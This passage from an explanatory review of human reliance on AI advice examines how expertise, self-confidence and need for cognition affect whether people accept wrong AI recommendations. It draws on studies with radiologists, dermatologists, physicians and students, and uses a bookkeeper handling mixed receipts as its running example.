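The forcing function must not mention mixed receipts, because that would reveal where the AI errs to participants who are not supposed to know. To test a prompt that does mention them, researchers could teach everyone where the AI errs, then show half the specific prompt and half a general one, such as "Think before you accept."

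### A prompt for mixed receipts

"Be careful with mixed receipts" names a failure region but leaves the bookkeeper to work out what to look for and what to do. An if-then plan can supply both:

"If a receipt lists something for the business and something for the home, I will look up the tax rule before I see the software's proposal."

The region is mixed receipts, the cue is the two kinds of item, and the action is looking up the rule. The software could help her follow the plan by displaying a question before it shows a proposal: "Does this receipt list anything for private use?" If she answers yes, it opens the tax rule and prompts her for her own answer before showing the proposal. If she answers no, it shows the proposal immediately. If she can't tell, it replaces the product codes with full product names.

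Whether this is worthwhile depends on how well she answers the question. Suppose answering takes her 20 seconds per receipt, or about $167 of her time for 1,000 receipts. As in the earlier example, looking up a rule costs $5 and gives her the right answer 90% of the time, and each error costs the client $15.

| How she answers the question | Rules she looks up | Errors avoided | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
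| Recognises every mixed receipt, with no false alarms | 200 | 100 | $333 |
| Recognises 80%, and mistakes 5% of ordinary receipts for mixed | 200 | 78 | $3 |

She looks up 200 rules in both cases, but in the second, 40 of those lookups are for ordinary receipts, and the saving almost disappears. The question would more easily be worth asking if errors were more expensive or if the software asked it only about receipts from shops that sell both groceries and stationery.

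She may also start to click "no" without reading, since that is right for 800 of every 1,000 receipts. The developer could check for this by having someone else sort a sample of the receipts and comparing their answers with hers.

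## Expertise, self-confidence and need for cognition

Two bookkeepers can take the same lesson about mixed receipts and see the same question on the screen, yet only one may act on what she knows. Researchers have tried to explain the difference by personal traits. Three of these traits, expertise, self-confidence and need for cognition, should matter at different steps.

| Trait | How researchers measure it | What it should help with |
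|---|---|---|
| Domain expertise | Years of practice, or a test of the subject | Recognising the case, and having a better answer than the AI's |
| Self-confidence | The person's estimate of her own accuracy, compared with her real accuracy | Overriding the AI when she is more likely to be right, and only then |
| Need for cognition | Agreement with statements such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems" | Making the effort to check |

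Knowledge of AI is different from domain expertise. A tax accountant may know mixed receipts well but not know how the software fails, while the reverse may be true of a programmer. The claim that experts are safe from an AI's errors could refer to either kind of expert.

### How far experts resist wrong advice

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms to rate, along with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

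Experience made a large difference here, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong after a wrong suggestion. These figures don't show how the radiologists would have done alone. If correct suggestions helped the inexperienced radiologists more, that would explain part of their larger drop in accuracy.

Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, measured how right and wrong advice changed people's initial answers. They asked 223 dermatologists, with 15 years of experience on average, to rate 24 skin lesions on a scale from definitely benign to definitely malignant. After each rating, the dermatologists saw an AI's rating and could change their own. They had read that the AI was about 80% accurate, and the researchers made it wrong on five lesions.

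| The AI's advice | Ratings | Dermatologists right before advice | Right after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 4,237 | 67% | 70% |
| Wrong | 1,115 | 51% | 44% |
| All | 5,352 | 64% | 65% |

Wrong advice lowered the dermatologists' accuracy by about seven points, while right advice raised it by only three. Because the advice was right almost four times as often as it was wrong, their overall accuracy still rose by one point. Someone who adopted every recommendation would have been right in 79% of cases.

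The dermatologists seldom changed their answers, whether the advice was right or wrong. They corrected 10% of their wrong answers after right advice and gave up 14% of their right answers after wrong advice. These rates give a bias, *c*, of about 1.2 toward keeping their own answers and a sensitivity, *d*′, of about −0.2, so their expertise did not help them tell right advice from wrong.

Küper and colleagues also measured how far people moved the slider towards the AI's rating, and found that they moved it slightly further when the advice was right than when it was wrong. Both results can be true, because a rating counted as right only if it was clearly on the correct side of the scale. For a benign lesion, moving a rating from 35 to 45 would turn a right answer into a wrong one, while moving it from 90 to 70 would leave a wrong answer wrong.

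Working alone, the dermatologists were also less accurate on the lesions where the AI was wrong (51%) than on the others (67%), although the researchers had chosen those lesions without regard to difficulty. There were only five such lesions, so the difference may be due to chance. Even so, these experts often had no better answer than the AI's when it was wrong.

Dermatologists with more experience tended to trust the AI less. Through this lower trust, an extra ten years of practice was associated with a RAIR about one point lower and an RSR about one point higher. Dermatologists with more than five years of experience did not gain significantly more or less from the AI than those with fewer. The evidence for an effect of experience is weak, because the researchers' planned model did not fit the data, so they analysed each trait separately, and because experience cannot be randomly assigned.

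### What experts lose by resisting

Years of practice are a rough measure of skill. *Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) used a bird identification test to sort 136 people into 83 experts and 53 non-experts. Participants then identified 12 birds, first alone and then with an AI that was right on six of them. The AI explained each answer with either a written description or three photographs of similar birds.

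With the AI's help, non-experts' accuracy rose from about 7% to 44%, still below the AI's own 50%. Experts' accuracy rose from about 47% to 56%, above the AI's. Experts were more likely than non-experts to keep a right answer when the AI's advice was wrong, but less likely to accept the advice when it was right.

The comparison on wrong advice is weaker than it looks from the number of participants, because non-experts' initial answers were seldom right. If they were about as accurate on the birds the AI got wrong as on the others, the whole group had only about two dozen right answers that wrong advice could have overturned.

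Explanations could also mislead the experts. When the AI named the wrong species and supported its answer with three photographs of that species, experts kept their right answer only 29% of the time. They kept it 57% of the time when the photographs did not match the species the AI named. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that inconsistent photographs made people doubt the AI, while consistent ones made a wrong answer convincing.

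This could weaken a warning about the kinds of cases an AI gets wrong. Suppose a birdwatcher knows that an AI often confuses two woodpeckers. If it names the wrong one and shows her three good photographs of that species, she may decide that the AI is right this time. She would need to know that the photographs show what the named species looks like and are not independent evidence that she saw it.

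### Training in AI instead of the subject

Doctors already have medical knowledge, so a course on AI might supply what they lack. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 preprint, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically.

Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. The researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations for a randomly chosen half of the physicians. This group's accuracy was about 14 percentage points lower than the other group's. If the errors didn't affect accuracy on the three cases with error-free recommendations, they must have lowered it by about 28 points on the other three.

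The trial was small. Its protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, records 50 participants and specifies that the people who graded the diagnoses did not know which group each physician was in. The result is good evidence that trained physicians can still follow wrong advice, but it does not show whether the training helped, because every participant had received it. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points or more.

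The evidence on the benefits of correct advice has the same limit. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, another preprint from 2025, describes a trial with 60 physicians, all trained in AI. Those who could use a language model scored roughly 27 points higher than those with only conventional resources. That is a large gain from access to the model, and a doctor who ignored the model altogether because of Qazi's result might lose it. But because every physician in the trial was trained, we can't tell how much the training added.

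As far as the published descriptions indicate, neither course taught physicians about a specific kind of case on which the model tends to fail, so neither trial shows whether learning this would have helped them.

*College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* (Ren, 2026) reports an experiment in which 228 Chinese undergraduates answered reasoning questions with help from GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model. Students who rated their own AI literacy higher accepted less wrong advice. Students who had met similar tasks before, or who felt more capable academically, did not accept significantly less. Frequent AI users accepted more wrong advice.

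These are correlations with self-ratings, and some of Ren's figures do not fit together. In the group that used the AI without extra prompts, students' final answers matched the AI's on 59% of questions, and they accepted 62% of its wrong answers. Since the AI was right 66% of the time, these students could have answered at most about 51% of the questions correctly, but Ren reports 72%. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the study cannot settle whether knowledge of AI protects people better than knowledge of the subject.

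### Knowing how good one's own answers are

A bookkeeper who knows how often the software gets mixed receipts wrong also needs to know how often she does. Suppose she knows the software is right on 40% of them. If she is right on 35% but thinks she is right on 70%, she will override the software and do slightly worse than if she had followed it. If she is right on 70% but thinks she is right on 35%, she will follow the software and do much worse than she would have on her own.

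In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju studied the *Dunning-Kruger effect*, the tendency of people who are bad at a task to overestimate how well they do it. Their 249 participants answered two sets of six logic questions, first alone and then again after seeing advice from an AI that was right on four of the six in each set. After each set, participants estimated how many of their final answers were right.

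People who overestimated their score on the first set made worse use of the AI's advice. They accepted 27% of the correct advice that could have fixed their mistakes, compared with 58% among people who had judged their score correctly. They were no better at rejecting wrong advice.

Between the two sets, half of the participants did a tutorial with four more questions, two of which the AI got wrong. They then learned the right answers and read why any wrong choice they had made was wrong. The other half answered the same four questions without feedback. The tutorial group's estimates of their own scores became more accurate, but their reliance changed in opposite directions.

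| Measure | Had underestimated themselves (37 people), before and after | Had overestimated themselves (50 people), before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Right final answers | 73%, 55% | 46%, 51% |
| RAIR | 68%, 45% | 24%, 36% |
| RSR | 72%, 30% | 29%, 52% |

The tutorial appeared to help people who had overestimated themselves and harm those who had underestimated themselves. All three declines among the underestimators were significant, but the improvements among the overestimators were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers suggest that the underestimators learned they were better than they had thought, saw the AI make mistakes, and then relied on it too little.

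A simpler explanation, however, is *regression to the mean*. Suppose everyone has the same ability, gets four questions right on average, and always guesses that they got four right. Those who get only three right through bad luck have overestimated themselves, and those who get five right through good luck have underestimated themselves. On the next set, both groups will tend to score about four, with or without a tutorial. Scores would therefore rise among those who had overestimated themselves and fall among those who had underestimated themselves, as they do in the table.

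It could also explain part of the link between overestimation and poor reliance on the first set, since using the AI badly lowers a person's score, which makes her estimate more likely to be too high. RSR is especially unstable here because each set contained only two pieces of wrong advice.

The researchers could have checked the tutorial's effect on modest people by comparing those who had it with those who did not, but they report only the change within the tutorial group. Across all participants, the tutorial made no significant difference to accuracy or reliance on the second set. The tutorial may therefore harm modest people, and developers should test for this, but the effect has not yet been established.

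Random assignment gives better evidence. In *"Are You Really Sure?"* (2024), Shuai Ma and colleagues compared three methods for correcting people's confidence in their own answers: asking them to consider why the opposite answer might be right, having them think of their confidence as a bet, and giving them feedback on how their confidence compared with their accuracy. In a further experiment, people who received confidence calibration made better decisions with an AI than people who did not, and relied on it more sensibly in some respects but not all.

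This supports the idea that self-knowledge affects reliance, but it concerns people's general confidence, and the bookkeeper needs to know how accurate she is on mixed receipts. She could know that she is right on 90% of ordinary receipts and carry the same confidence over to mixed ones.

### Willingness to think hard

People with a high need for cognition enjoy difficult thinking, so they should be more willing to check an answer they have reason to doubt. In the experiment with meal photographs, Buçinca and colleagues measured this trait with four questions and analyzed high and low scorers separately. The table covers the questions the AI got wrong.

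| Decision and need for cognition | Right with ordinary designs | Right with forcing functions |
|---|---|---|
| Ingredient to remove, high | 8% | 29% |
| Ingredient to remove, low | 9% | 26% |
| Complete decision, high | 2% | 11% |
| Complete decision, low | 3% | 6% |

Forcing functions helped high and low scorers about equally to find the right ingredient to remove. On the complete decision, which also required choosing the best replacement, only high scorers improved significantly. But a significant result in one group and not in the other does not show that the groups differ. By a rough calculation from the published statistics, the difference between the two gains could easily be due to chance.

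High scorers were also better at the task. With the ordinary designs, they got 44% of complete decisions right, compared with 25% for low scorers. Their larger gain might therefore reflect skill, which helps people find the best replacement once they decide to look for it. Their enjoyment of thinking also did not protect them from the AI's errors. With the ordinary designs, they accepted its complete wrong decision 39% of the time. Low scorers did so 22% of the time, apparently because they made more mistakes of their own.

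Buçinca and colleagues call this analysis a limited internal audit. They did it because they worried that an aid to thinking might mainly benefit people who already like to think, and so widen the gap between users. Their results don't show that this happened, but they are a reason to check for it in other experiments.

Among the dermatologists, need for cognition was not significantly related to trust in the AI or reliance on it. Küper and colleagues did not use forcing functions, so this result is not a direct contradiction. The AI gave a rating without reasons, which may have left dermatologists who enjoy thinking with little to analyse. A questionnaire about enjoying complex problems may also distinguish poorly between people who all chose to become medical specialists.

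*Cognitive style*, as Spitzer and colleagues use the term, is a person's preference for information in words or in pictures, not how much effort she makes. In their experiment, people with a weaker preference for words did better when the AI's explanations used photographs, and people with a stronger preference did better with written descriptions (*p* = 0.044). The pattern is plausible, but it was one of 18 hypotheses, so one result at this level could well be chance. It would be premature to give each bookkeeper a different kind of warning on this basis.

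### Who benefits from learning a failure region

Very few researchers have tested whether these traits change what people do with a lesson about where an AI fails. *Knowing About Knowing* describes two studies by Chiang and colleagues that each cover part of the question. In one, a tutorial on machine learning reduced overreliance among people who were good at the task and did not affect the others. In the other, people overrelied less on a model for data unlike its training data after a short lesson explained that it may do worse in such cases. The first compared people of different skill but taught them about AI in general, while the second taught something closer to a failure region.

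The prediction test by Stringham and colleagues did both, and people without a computer science background improved more. But that test was small and uncontrolled, and people who start with worse predictions have more room to improve.

A proper test would randomly give half of the experts and half of the novices a lesson about the region where the AI errs, and compare how much the lesson changed each group's reliance inside and outside that region. The researchers would have to choose the trait in advance, because if they measured five unrelated traits and none of them mattered, at least one would still have a 23% chance of looking significant at the usual 5% level (1 − 0.95⁵).

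A developer does not have to wait for such a test, because she can measure more directly how well people judge mixed receipts. The software could give the bookkeeper ten of them to decide alone and then show her the right answers, instead of asking how many years she has worked or whether she likes hard problems. Someone who is right on 70% of such receipts has an 85% chance of getting at least six right, while someone who is right on 35% has only a 9% chance. The software could tell people who get six or more right to trust their own judgement on mixed receipts, and tell the rest to look up the rule.
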